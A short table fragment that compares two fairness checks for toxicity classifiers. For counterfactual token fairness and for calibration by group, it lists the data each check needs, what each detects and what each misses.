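| Counterfactual token fairness | Sentences with replaceable identity terms | Scores that change with the identity term | Errors that are the same for every group, and indirect references to a group |
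| Calibration by group | Toxicity labels and enough comments at each score level | Scores that mean different things for different groups | Whether the classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments |
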